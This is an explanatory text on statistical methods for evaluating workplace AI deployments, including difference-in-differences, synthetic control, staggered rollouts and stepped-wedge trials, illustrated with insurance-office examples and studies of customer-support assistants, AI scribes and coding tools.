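This calculation treats the rates as exact. The full method also allows for chance variation, including uncertainty about the earlier difference. In the two-office example, the ordinary interval includes zero even at M = 0, so there is no firm conclusion that a violation could overturn. A study with more data can report its interval at several values of M. *Heart Failure's First Shock and Nurse-Led Chronic Care* (2026), a health study, reports intervals from M = 0 to M = 2 in steps of 0.5 and treats an effect as not robust at any value where the interval includes zero.

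Rambachan and Roth suggest M = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are similar numbers of periods before and after. The bound suits occasional shocks, such as staff shortages, that are likely to be about as large after the deployment as before. For slow drifts, they instead propose extending the earlier difference in a straight line and allowing a limited departure from it. For the claims office, the straight line gives an estimated effect of −0.3 points, the same as the controlled interrupted time series, and a departure of 0.3 points would be enough to remove it.

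The relative-magnitudes bound depends on the largest difference between the trends in the earlier period. If the trends had been exactly parallel then, that difference would be zero and the bound would allow no violation at any M, even in the example of the boys' heights. An analyst who includes only a few calm months gets a reassuringly narrow range for the same reason. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) notes that analysts could use the average earlier violation instead of the largest, which would narrow the range further. The bound cannot account for a kind of event that did not happen in the earlier period, so it is worth asking what changed at either office around the deployment date.

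### Picking the offices with the most errors

Comparisons between offices also make the model look better than it is if the offices with the highest error rates get it first, because unusually high error rates tend to fall on their own. This effect is called regression to the mean.

Suppose an insurer with many offices picks those with the worst figures in month 12. They average 5.0%, and the others average 4.0%. If 60% of an office's distance from the overall average typically persists six months later, the gap of 1.0 point would shrink to 0.6 on its own. A useless model would appear to have cut the error rate by 0.4 points. In general, the bias is

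(ρ − 1) × (the gap between the groups before deployment)

where ρ is the share that persists. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, derive this result and show that when units can select on their past outcomes in any way, parallel trends is guaranteed only if deviations persist in full on average. They could check the method on an American job-training programme that also had a randomised experiment. Without adjustment for the participants' characteristics, difference-in-differences was far from the experimental result. Adjustment reduced the bias.

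If the insurer instead runs its pilot in its best offices, the bias reverses and the model looks worse than it is. In either case, the analyst should find out how managers chose the offices and which months they looked at. Leaving those months out of the baseline helps if the period of high errors was short. Projecting a recent rise in errors forward as a trend would increase the bias, because the analyst would credit the model with ending a temporary rise.

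Matching each chosen office with another that had the same error rate in month 12 makes sense if managers chose offices because of that month's figure and nothing else relevant separates them. It can mislead if the two groups usually have different error rates. Suppose the chosen offices always have an error rate of about 5% because they handle complex claims, and the others are usually at 4%. A matched office at 5% is then probably having a bad month. Its rate will drift back towards 4%, making the model look worse than it is. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) warns that matching on other characteristics that vary over time carries the same risk. Fixed characteristics, such as the type of insurance an office handles, are safer.

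### Spillover between the offices

If the sister office starts using the model's template letters, its errors fall too, and the comparison understates the benefit. Suppose the letters caused 0.2 points of the sister office's 0.7-point fall. Without them, its rate would have fallen by 0.5 points, so the claims office's counterfactual error rate is 3.6% and the true effect is −0.6 points, not −0.4. Bad habits can also spread, in which case the comparison understates the harm.

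Moving people or work has a less predictable effect. If the insurer transfers its most careful handlers to the office with the new tool, errors fall there and rise at the sister office, and both changes make the model look more effective. Sending difficult claims to the sister office produces the same bias. The model looks less effective if handlers who have learned from it move to the sister office. The insurer can log the transfers and count each handler's claims under the office where the handler worked before deployment. This stops transfers from changing who is in each group, but it dilutes the estimate if people gain or lose access to the model when they move. A comparison office that rarely exchanges staff with the office using the model is better, if its claims are similar enough.

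Staff at the comparison office may also use public chatbots on their own. If chatbot use at the claims office would have grown equally without the official tool, difference-in-differences still gives the right deployment effect. It does not give the effect of using AI compared with using none. As an estimate of that effect, it makes the benefit look too small if the chatbots reduce errors and too large if they cause errors. The estimate of the deployment effect is biased in the same directions if staff at the comparison office turn to chatbots because they did not get the official tool.

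*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) faced this problem in comparing open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding assistant, with similar projects that did not. Files in 382 of the 806 adopting projects suggested that their developers might also use other AI tools. The estimated effects on code quality were somewhat stronger among projects without such files, as one would expect if the use of other tools makes the measured effect smaller. But using a chatbot in a browser adds no such files to a project, so the paper interprets its estimates as the effect of Cursor compared with current practice, not with work done without AI. An insurer could learn more by asking handlers at both offices, before and after the deployment, how often they use chatbots.

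### Synthetic control: when everyone gets the model on one day

If the insurer gives the model to all its offices at once, it has no office left to compare. It may still be able to use other insurers or a different line of business as "donors". Even if no single donor resembles the insurer closely, a weighted average of them might. The synthetic control method chooses weights, usually positive and adding up to 1, so that this average follows the insurer's own error rate as closely as possible before the deployment. After the deployment, the average with the same weights estimates what the insurer's error rate would have been without the model.

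Suppose the best weights for three donors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In month 12 their error rates are 3.8%, 4.6% and 4.1%, which average to 4.1%, the same as the insurer's. In month 18 the donors record 3.2%, 3.8% and 3.6%:

0.5 × 3.2 + 0.3 × 3.8 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 3.46%

The insurer records 3.0%, so the estimated effect is about −0.5 points. The weighted average should follow the insurer through many months of ups and downs before deployment, because with enough donors and few months, some set of weights will fit by chance. The analyst can repeat the estimate for each donor as if it had deployed the model. If several donors show gaps of half a point, the insurer's gap is unremarkable.

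Synthetic control assumes that units with the same past outcomes would have had the same future outcomes on average without the model. *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method* (2019) discusses how this exposes it to regression to the mean, as with matching. If an insurer's error rate is permanently high, its synthetic control may give most of the weight to insurers whose error rates were only temporarily high. Their error rates would then fall, which would make the model look worse than it is.

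Sometimes no weights fit well, for example because the insurer's error rate is higher than every donor's. For such cases, *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) applies the same logic as Rambachan and Roth's bounds. It allows the insurer to drift from its donors by up to a set amount per period and widens the interval to cover the worst case. For error rates, the practical obstacle is usually the data, because the donors would have to count errors the same way as the insurer, share their monthly figures and not have deployed a similar model.

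## Staggered rollouts: when teams get the model at different times

Few large organisations can train everyone and issue every licence on one day, so they often give a new tool to some teams weeks or months before others. In such a staggered rollout, the teams still waiting serve as a comparison group. Their error rates help to show what would have happened without the model in the teams that already have it. Waiting teams usually do similar work and count errors in the same way, which the outside donors for a synthetic control often don't.

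Several start dates also make coincidence a less plausible explanation for a fall in error rates. Suppose an insurer introduces a new claim form everywhere in month 13, and three groups of offices get the model in months 13, 17 and 21. The form can't easily explain why error rates start falling in month 17 in the second group and in month 21 in the third, although training that always comes with the model still could.

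The comparison relies on parallel trends, so it matters how managers chose the order. If the offices with the most errors went first, their error rates would probably have fallen anyway. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* is a field experiment at a company whose chat agents got access to AI-suggested replies on many different dates. It tested whether five agent characteristics predicted these start dates, and none was a statistically significant predictor. However, the test was not very precise. Agents who worked only in chat got the tool an estimated 29 days earlier than those who also worked in other channels, with a 95% interval from about 62 days earlier to 5 days later.

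### How two-way fixed effects can go wrong

For decades, the usual way to analyse a staggered rollout was a two-way fixed effects regression, in which a single coefficient, β, estimates the effect of deploying the language model. This estimate can be wrong even when parallel trends holds exactly and the data contain no noise. Suppose team A gets the language model in period 2 and team B in period 3, and both teams' error rates would have stayed at 5% without it.

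| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A's error rate | 5% | 4% (with model) | 2% (with model) |
| Team B's error rate | 5% | 5% | 4% (with model) |

The model lowers A's rate by 1 point in period 2 and by 3 points in period 3, and it lowers B's rate by 1 point in period 3. The average effect is (−1 − 3 − 1) / 3 = −1.67 points, but the regression gives β = 0.

With this schedule, β is the simple average of two difference-in-differences comparisons:

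- A against B, from period 1 to period 2: (4 − 5) − (5 − 5) = −1
- B against A, from period 2 to period 3: (4 − 5) − (2 − 4) = +1

The comparison from period 1 to period 2 is sound because B doesn't have the model yet. From period 2 to period 3, the regression uses A as the comparison for B, although A already has the model. A's error rate falls by 2 points because the model is helping it more than before. The regression subtracts this fall from B's change, as if B's rate would have fallen by 2 points without the model, so B's 1-point improvement appears as a 1-point worsening.

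Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the two-way fixed effects estimate is always a weighted average of simple comparisons like these, a result that *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) extends to treatments that vary in amount. The same estimate can also be written as a weighted sum of the true effects:

β = 1 × (−1) − ½ × (−3) + ½ × (−1) = 0

The weights add up to 1, but A's effect in period 3 has a negative weight, so the more the model helps A in that period, the worse it looks. If A's rate had fallen to 1% instead of 2%, β would have been +0.5, implying that the model had increased errors even though it had reduced them every time.

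The problem comes from effects that change over time. If A's rate had stayed at 4% in period 3, β would have been −1, the correct answer. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) calls the necessary condition a stable treatment effect, meaning that each group's effect must stay constant once it starts but may differ between groups. This condition is hard to meet when a language model is used at work, because people learn when to trust it and vendors update it.

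Including a team that never gets the model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If we add a team C that stays at 6% in all three periods, β becomes −1. The model's effect on team A in period 3 then has a weight of zero, so the largest improvement in the data doesn't affect the estimate.

### Estimating each effect separately

Newer methods avoid using teams that already have the model as comparisons. One of them, by Callaway and Sant'Anna, estimates a separate effect for each group of teams that started together, in each period after they started. *Difference-in-Differences when Parallel Trends Holds Conditional on Covariates* (2024) calls these group-time average treatment effects the building blocks of its analysis. For teams that start in period g, the effect in period t is

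ATT(g, t) = (their average change from period g − 1 to period t) − (the average change over the same periods in teams still without the model)

ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated, which is the average effect on the teams that got the model. With team C in the data, the three effects are:

- A in period 2: (4 − 5) − 0 = −1, where 0 is the average change in B and C
- A in period 3: (2 − 5) − (6 − 6) = −3
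- B in period 3: (4 − 5) − (6 − 6) = −1

The analyst then chooses how to average them. Weighting each team-period equally gives −1.67. Averaging within each team first, then across teams, gives −1.5, because A no longer gets extra weight for starting earlier. An insurer that wants to know how many errors the model prevented would instead weight each effect by the number of claims.

Without team C, analysts can estimate only A's effect in period 2 this way. By period 3 both A and B have the model, so there is no team without it to compare them with. To measure longer-term effects, an organisation has to keep some teams waiting, ideally as a holdout chosen at random. Analysts usually drop teams that had the model from the start of the data, because those teams have no earlier error rate for comparison.

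Imputation, the approach that Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess developed, uses the same data in a different order:

1. Fit the team and period intercepts using only observations without the model. Here, that means A in period 1, B in periods 1 and 2, and C throughout.
2. Use those intercepts to predict the error rate that each team would have had without the model. For A in periods 2 and 3 and for B in period 3, the prediction is 5%.
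3. Subtract the predictions from the actual rates, which gives −1, −3 and −1.
4. Average the differences, which gives −1.67.

*Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) describes a close relative that replaces the last two steps with a second regression. The customer-chat experiment used a more flexible version of imputation, which predicts the outcome without the tool as

Y_it(0) = a_i + c_t + λ_i·f_t + (the effect of measured characteristics) + e_it

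The extra term λ_i·f_t lets a shared influence, such as a busy season (f_t), affect some agents more than others (λ_i). Such uneven effects would violate the parallel-trends assumption of ordinary difference-in-differences. The analyst has to estimate λ_i from each agent's record before the tool arrives, so that record must be reasonably long.

With real data, the two approaches can give different answers because they use different baselines. The Callaway–Sant'Anna formula measures change from the last period before the model arrives. Imputation averages over all the earlier periods, which makes it less sensitive to one unusual month but more sensitive to slow drift. Suppose an office's error rate was already falling by 0.1 points a month relative to other offices, and the model had no effect. In the first month with the model, the formula would estimate an effect of −0.1 points. Imputation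 with 12 months of history would estimate −0.65, because its baseline is centered six and a half months earlier.

### Reading an event-study plot

Analysts usually show the results of a staggered rollout in an event-study plot. The horizontal axis shows the time since each team got the model, with negative numbers for the periods before. The vertical axis shows the average estimated effect at each time, usually with a 95% confidence interval. In the three-team example, the estimate for the first period with the model is −1, averaged over teams A and B. The estimate for the next period is −3 and includes only team A.

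If parallel trends held before the rollout, the estimates for that period should be close to zero. In the customer-chat experiment, the intervals for all 30 days before the start included zero. The appendix presents this as verification of the parallel-trends assumption, but such a test cannot verify it.

The shape to the right of zero shows whether the effect came at once or grew. Agents in the chat experiment replied faster as soon as they got the tool, and the effect then stayed about the same. Two-way fixed effects works when the effect is stable like this, and the regression and the imputation method led to the same conclusions. The appendix gives three possible reasons for the stability: the tool was easy to use, the vendor didn't update the model during the study, and the company didn't change how it assigned chats. It also cites Chiu and colleagues' replication of over 30 studies,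 in which the newer estimators generally didn't change the main findings. A staggered rollout therefore doesn't by itself make a two-way fixed effects estimate wrong, but readers need the event study to judge whether the effect was stable.

Estimates at the far right of the plot need care because they come from fewer teams. In the chat experiment, only agents who started on 18 January 2021 had used the tool for 315 days by the time the data ended. Changes in the mix of teams can also create a trend that no team experienced. If the model always lowers errors by 2 points in early teams and by 1 point in an equal number of late teams, the plot begins at −1.5 and moves to −2 once the late teams drop out. Analysts can check for this by plotting only the teams they observe for the whole period.

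The baseline for the points before the start can also mislead. Some software compares each of these points with the period just before it, but compares every later point with the last period before the model. Suppose a model that has no effect on errors arrives in an office whose error rate is already falling by 0.1 points a month relative to the others. The earlier points all sit at −0.1, a flat line that looks almost harmless. The later points are −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, which looks like a benefit that grows with experience. If every point used the last period before the model as its baseline, the plot would show one straight line through the start date.

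### Testing the methods where the true effect is known

In real rollouts nobody knows the true effect, so researchers test estimators on simulated data. In *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, Alenezi (2026) simulated 5,000 software teams for a year. 30% of the teams never got the AI tools, and the rest got them in week 16, 24 or 32. Alenezi also simulated each adopting team a second time without AI, using the same random numbers. The two runs were identical up to the start date, so the difference afterwards was the true effect.

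The outcome closest to an error rate was the change failure rate, the percentage of software releases that fail in production. The simulated AI tools raised it by 4.14 percentage points on average. The estimates were:

| Method | Estimated rise (points) | 95% interval | Difference from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after, adopting teams only | 4.53 | 4.40 to 4.67 | +0.39 |
| Two-way fixed effects | 3.82 | 3.65 to 3.95 | −0.32 |
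| Callaway–Sant'Anna | 4.33 | 4.07 to 4.63 | +0.19 |

The before-and-after estimate was too high because defects were becoming more common in all teams, with or without AI. The two-way fixed effects estimate was 8% too low because the effect grew in the weeks after adoption, and its estimate of the rise in release frequency was 16% too low. Both methods gave narrow intervals that excluded the true effect. The Callaway–Sant'Anna interval was almost twice as wide as the two-way fixed effects interval, but it included the true effect.

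The bias from two-way fixed effects was much smaller here than in the example with teams A and B. Many simulated teams never got the tools, and the effect stopped growing after about three months. The bias would probably be larger in a rollout that soon reached everyone while the effect was still growing.

Alenezi's simulated event study included six estimates for periods before adoption, when the true effect was zero, and one of the six intervals excluded zero. If the six tests were independent, at least one interval would exclude zero in about 26% of such studies. A single significant estimate before adoption is therefore weak evidence against parallel trends, though a consistent slope across those periods would be stronger.

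In Alenezi's simulation, the Callaway–Sant'Anna method detected the rise in failed releases 89% of the time with 48 teams. Testing whether the rise was smaller in teams with better engineering practices required 384 teams for similar power. These numbers are optimistic because the simulation had no measurement errors and the timing of adoption was unrelated to how good a team was. The rise in failures follows from Alenezi's assumptions about AI-written code, so it is useful for testing the methods but is not evidence about real software teams.

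### An early rollout in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) examined the best-known staggered rollout of a language model, which began before ChatGPT was widely used at work. It studied 5,172 customer-support agents for a large business-software company. Agents got an assistant built on GPT-3 at different times. The assistant followed their chats and suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. The study compared agents with and without access as the tool spread, and found that access raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average.

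Issues resolved per hour is mainly a measure of speed. It is the number of chats an agent handles per hour multiplied by the share that end with the issue resolved. Most of the 15% increase came from shorter chats and from handling more of them at once, and the share resolved rose only slightly. That share is the closest of these measures to an error rate, but an unresolved chat is not always the agent's mistake, and a chat counted as resolved can still contain wrong advice. Customers were also politer and asked for a supervisor less often, which suggests that service did not get worse overall, but neither measure shows whether the answers were correct.

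The effect also varied with agents' experience and skill. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled agents became slightly faster but had slightly lower-quality conversations. Even so, they followed the suggestions more over time. A company that judged the tool by its average effect could miss this small decline in quality among the people it relies on for difficult cases.

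Two of the study's findings suggest that the effect changed over time. Agents followed the suggestions more closely as they used the tool longer, and those who followed them more gained more. Agents also kept some of their gains during software outages, when the assistant made no suggestions, so they seem to have learned from it. A two-way fixed effects regression could then underestimate the benefit by comparing new users of the tool with experienced ones.

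### Stepped-wedge trials

In a stepped-wedge trial, the organisation randomises the order in which teams get the model. Managers can't send the most eager or most troubled teams first, so any differences between early and late teams at the outset are due to chance. Because every team eventually gets the model, this kind of trial is easier to agree to than one that leaves half the staff without it.

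Randomising the order doesn't remove the need to account for calendar time. More teams have the model in later periods, so anything that changes over time becomes mixed up with the model. Suppose an insurer has 12 offices and draws four to start in each of periods 2, 3 and 4. The model is useless, but error rates everywhere fall from 4.0% to 3.8%, 3.6% and 3.4%. The average with the model is

(1 × 3.8 + 2 × 3.6 + 3 × 3.4) / 6 = 3.53%

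and the average without it is

(3 × 4.0 + 2 × 3.8 + 1 × 3.6) / 6 = 3.87%

The model has no effect on the error rate but appears to have lowered it by 0.33 points. A regression with an intercept for each period correctly gives zero because it compares offices only at the same date.

That regression is usually also two-way fixed effects or something similar, and randomizing the rollout order doesn't prevent bias when the effect changes over time. Suppose the model lowers an office's error rate by 0.2 points in its first period, 0.4 in its second and 0.6 in its third. The average effect across all office-periods with the model is −0.33 points, but a regression with an intercept for each office and period gives −0.1, a smaller reduction than any office had in any period with the model. An analyst who expects staff to improve with practice should plan to estimate the effect separately for each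 length of exposure.

The number of offices limits the power of such a trial. Suppose each of the 12 offices handles 5,000 claims per period, with an error rate of about 4%. Chance gives each rate a standard deviation of 0.28 points. Temporary local events, such as an experienced handler's illness, add another 0.3, so the total is

√(0.28² + 0.30²) = 0.41 points

The offices also differ permanently, with a standard deviation of 1 point, but giving each office its own intercept removes those differences. For this schedule and a constant effect, the standard error is

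√0.3 × 0.41 = 0.22 points

The factor 0.3 depends only on which offices have the model in which periods. The true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.63 points, for the study to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Doubling the claims per office would lower this minimum only to 0.55 points, because more claims don't reduce the effect of local events. Doubling the number of offices would lower it to 0.44.

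An ordinary randomised trial could do about as well if the insurer recorded errors for two periods before giving the model to six of the offices, and for two periods afterwards. It could detect an effect as small as 0.66 points and would still have a comparison group at the end. If six offices instead had the model for all four periods and six never had it, a comparison of their averages could detect only effects of about 1.65 points or more, because the permanent differences between offices would remain. An organisation would therefore choose a stepped wedge mainly because it has already decided to give everyone the model, or can't train everyone at once.

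### A stepped-wedge trial of an AI scribe

Both reasons applied at UW Health, a hospital and clinic system in Wisconsin, when it introduced software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a 24-week trial that randomly assigned 66 clinicians to three waves, which got access in weeks 1, 7 and 13.

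The trial was designed to measure clinicians' well-being, not their errors. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that a burnout score on a five-point scale fell by 0.44 points and a professional fulfilment score rose by 0.14. The rise in fulfilment had a p-value of 0.04, which was not significant because the trial had two main outcomes and set a threshold of 0.025 for each.

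The analysis in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) included an effect for each time period and a separate starting level for each clinician. The starting levels mattered because randomization happened to put clinicians with more burnout in the last wave. Their average burnout score before the trial was 2.74, against 2.36 and 2.33 in the other waves. Without an adjustment, the waiting group would have looked worse from the start, making the tool look more effective than it was.

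The estimated effects changed little over the trial, but everyone had access from week 13, so the second half had no waiting group. If burnout had fallen across the whole health system that winter, the trial could have separated that fall from a lasting benefit of the tool only by assuming that the tool affected all three waves the same way.

The measure closest to an operational error was whether the diagnosis codes used for billing matched the clinical note. In a sample of 6,110 notes, those written with the tool scored 6.87 out of 10, and those written without it scored 5.94. This comparison isn't randomized, even though the rollout order was, because it groups notes by whether clinicians used the tool. Clinicians may have used it for simpler visits, and notes written with it come from later in the trial on average. An intention-to-treat comparison within the same weeks would give stronger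 evidence.

In a pilot before the trial, UW Health simplified its note template to make room for the AI-written text and removed a list that reminded clinicians which diagnoses to document. The accuracy of diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35%, then returned to 80% after the team restored the list and retrained the staff. The fall counts as an effect of the deployment, even though the AI-written text didn't cause it, because UW Health would not have changed the template without the deployment.

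Afshar and colleagues found the problem by reading 797 visit records by hand. Every two weeks, they also ran a difference-in-differences analysis of how much clinicians used the tool and how long they spent on notes. None of these measures showed a statistically significant change around the time of the problem, so monitoring them could not replace checking the notes. For work outside normal hours, the interval ran from a fall of 1.2 hours a day to a rise of 1.9.

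### Separating first use from long use

A conventional stepped-wedge trial ends with everyone using the tool, so it reveals little about what happens after long use or if the tool is taken away. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they keep using them. They propose measuring four effects at any given time:

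- the global effect, which compares people who have always had the tool with people who have never had it
- the immediate effect, which compares people using it for the first time with people who have never had it
- the habituation effect, which compares people who have always had it with people using it for the first time
- the skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost it with people who have never had it

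The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If teams A and B would respond to the model in the same way, then in period 3 the immediate effect is −1 point, the habituation effect is −2 and the global effect is −3. A model might instead prevent many errors at first, while people check its output, and fewer once they stop checking. A trial that reported only the average could then show a moderate benefit while the benefit was disappearing.

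To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi stagger the dates when people stop using the tool as well as the dates when they start, and include some people who always have it and some who never do. In simulations, they compared this "stepped double wedge" with the common practice of switching the tool on and off at random from one decision to the next. Random switching gave biased estimates when people came to over-rely on the tool, grew tired of its alerts or gradually learned when to trust it, because earlier use affected the decisions they made without it. The double wedge avoids that bias, but its estimates vary more, so it needs more people.

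The design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. At UW Health, the vendor could update the scribe without notice, so a change in its effect between week 2 and week 15 could have come from changes in the clinicians' habits or from a software update.

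## What staggered adoption of AI coding tools shows about software quality

Software projects are convenient for studying staggered adoption because those on GitHub, a site where developers share code, keep a dated public record of every change. Researchers can follow hundreds of projects before and after they began using an AI tool. But the record rarely includes operational errors, which in software are faults in released code that make it crash, give wrong results or expose data. These faults often surface months later, and companies usually keep the details private. Most studies therefore measure features of the code that may make errors more likely.

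### Four studies and their results

Hao He and colleagues compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding assistant Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 that did not. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file, which holds standing instructions for the tool. They used each project's age and recent activity to estimate its probability of adopting Cursor, then matched each adopter with three non-adopters that had similar probabilities and the same main programming language.

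In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied almost the same design to coding agents. These tools work with little supervision and submit their code as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can merge or reject. They dated each project's adoption to the month of its first pull request from an agent. Of the projects that adopted agents, 401 showed no trace of an earlier AI code editor and were matched to 606 others. Another 117 had already used such an editor and were matched to 73 others.

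In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) followed 74 Java projects that adopted AI tools and 77 that did not, from six months before adoption to six months after. They identified adoption from configuration files and from changes that listed an AI tool as co-author.

The fourth study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), took place inside a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used company logs to identify which developers used Cursor or Claude Code in each month up to April 2026. It compared 451 developers who adopted the tools with 113 who, according to the logs, never did.

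The three open-source studies use the imputation method. The company study's estimate for reverted changes comes from a simpler regression, with an intercept for each developer and one term for the period after the order. It therefore does not adjust for other month-to-month changes across the company.

| Study | Quality measure | Change after adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (Cursor) | Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% to +44% |
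| | Code complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, no earlier AI editor | Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +7% to +29% |
| | Code complexity | +35% | +20% to +51% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, earlier AI editor | Static-analysis warnings | +19% | −5% to +49% |
| | Code complexity | +43% | +14% to +79% |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Design smells per 1,000 lines | −6.7% | −11.0% to −2.3% |
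| | Number of design smells | +1.1% | −8% to +11% |
| He and colleagues (company) | Share of a developer's pull requests that are reverts | −0.4 points | Includes zero |

### What the measures count

Static-analysis software reads code without running it and flags patterns that might cause trouble. Some warnings are false alarms, and many concern style. In a sample of the Cursor adopters, He and colleagues found that the monthly number of new warnings per project rose by about 112 after adoption. Naming, tidiness, complexity and style accounted for about 68 of these. Warnings about logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7 a month and security warnings from 1.8 to 3.8, while warnings about the misuse of other software's functions fell from 17.8 to 13.4. This breakdown has no comparison group, but it shows why a 30% rise in warnings doesn't mean a 30% rise in errors.

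The complexity score measures how hard code is for a person to follow. Complicated code can work correctly, although someone who misunderstands it may break it later. The score is also a total for the whole project, so it tends to rise as the project grows.

Design smells are awkward patterns in how parts of a program depend on one another. The most common in the Java projects was a circular dependency, in which parts depend on each other in a loop. Design smells make software harder to change, but a program can contain hundreds of them and still produce correct results.

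Reverts are closer to operational errors. A revert undoes a change that the team had already merged, often because it caused a problem. But some reverts are precautionary, and developers repair many faults with a new change instead. The company study also counts each revert towards the developer who made it, even if it undoes a colleague's faulty AI-written code. The estimate of −0.4 points is therefore weak evidence about the code that adopters wrote. The company-wide share of reverts avoids this problem, and it fell slightly, but it has no comparison group.

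He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their own AI-written work. In the week after merging a pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which serves as a negative control outcome because faulty code should not lead to more new features. The two increases did not differ significantly, so these developers were busier in general. The check misses faults that colleagues fixed or that appeared after the two weeks it covered.

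### Rates that fall because the tool writes more code

Smells per thousand lines fell in the Java projects, which looks like an improvement in design. But the number of smells barely changed, while the amount of code grew by 12.8%:

1.011 / 1.128 = 0.90

The number of code smells per line falls by about 10% because the number of lines grows while the number of smells does not. The published figure is 6.7% because Larsen and Moghaddam added 1 to each rate before taking logarithms, which dampens changes in low rates. The lower rate is an improvement if the extra lines do useful work, but not if the tool just takes more lines to do the same job.

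The same thing can happen with reverts. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that a developer opens 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. Reverts therefore fall by about a fifth as a share of pull requests, even though the team has more of them to handle. In Alenezi's simulation, too, most of one improvement in the change failure rate came from more frequent, smaller releases, while failed releases fell only from 0.85 to 0.81 a week.

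A rate can also rise because the denominator shrinks. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a study of coding agents in open-source projects, found that bug fixes made up a larger share of changes after adoption. But the total number of changes had fallen, and an interrupted time series analysis found no robust rise in defect-related activity.

A coding tool produces the lines and pull requests that form the denominator of the error rate, so it can change the rate without changing the number of errors. A study of software therefore needs to report both. A claims office has less of this problem because its customers decide how many claims arrive.

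Raw totals are misleading in the other direction, since larger projects usually have more warnings and complexity. He et al. fitted a second model that tracks how each project's size, output and quality affect one another from month to month. With growth in the code held constant, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings (−1%, interval −7% to +6%) but increased complexity by 9% (3% to 16%). Most of the rise in warnings therefore seems to come from having more code.

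Larsen and Moghaddam instead conclude that quality per line got worse in the Cursor projects, citing 30% growth in warnings and 28.6% growth in code. But the 28.6% is the increase in lines added each month, not in the size of the projects, so the two figures cannot be combined into a rate per line.

### Finding out who uses the tool

A configuration file shows that somebody on a project set up the tool. It does not show how many people used it or for how long, and many developers use AI without leaving such a file. Both mistakes affect the estimate. Suppose that a tool adds 10 warnings a month to any project that really uses it. If a share f of the recorded adopters don't use it, and a share c of the comparison projects start using it unnoticed at the same time, the estimate is

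10 × (1 − f − c)

With f = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the study would find 7 extra warnings instead of 10.

Larsen and Moghaddam found signs of AI use in 8 of their 90 original comparison projects. Correcting for this changes the effect on smells per thousand lines from −6.7% to −7.4%. The correction misses AI use that left no traces. If half the comparison projects had unnoticed AI use with the same effect, the true effect would be twice the estimate. Unnoticed use pulls estimates towards zero, so it casts more doubt on the finding that the number of smells didn't change than on the finding that complexity rose.

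Usage logs are better evidence but still incomplete. At the company, 36 of the 113 developers with no AI use in the logs had opened at least one pull request labelled as AI-written. Another 87 developers had opened one before their first recorded use of AI. When He and colleagues identified AI use from both the labels and the logs, the estimated rise in pull requests per developer went from 42% to 51%.

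The formula assumes that misclassified projects otherwise resemble the rest, which may not be true. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links committed AI configuration files to a smaller decline in quality after projects adopt coding agents. A study that identifies adopters by these files may therefore select teams that manage the tools unusually well. In the Cursor study, the quality effects were larger in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of all changes. A real effect should produce that pattern, but projects dominated by a few enthusiasts may differ in other ways.

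*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compares projects written mainly in languages that GitHub's Copilot assistant officially supported with projects in other languages, so it does not need to detect which projects used Copilot. This resembles an intention-to-treat comparison, because a project's group depends only on its language. After Copilot's introduction, the projects in supported languages added 17.7% more lines of code, and their pull requests needed more rework. The design still assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Copilot.

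### Adoption in a busy month

Teams may adopt a tool just as they start a burst of work, which could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. The ways of dating adoption make this more likely, because a configuration file can appear only in a month when somebody is working on the project, and an agent's first pull request always falls in a month with at least one pull request. In projects without an earlier AI editor, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the number of lines added more than tripled in the month of adoption, but some of that increase might have happened without the tool.

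A temporary burst of work can look like a lasting loss of quality, because warnings and complexity are running totals. If a team writes 10,000 lines in a busy month and they contain 100 warnings, those warnings remain in later, quieter months until somebody removes them. The Cursor study found this pattern. Output rose for about two months, while the rise in warnings and complexity persisted. Cursor could have caused both, but so could a burst of work that led the team to install Cursor.

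He and colleagues matched projects on their activity in each of the previous six months and found no significant difference in trends before adoption. These steps help if adopters had been speeding up for some time, but they can't detect a burst that starts in the month of adoption. Limiting the analysis to months with at least 10 changes weakened the effects on quality without removing them.

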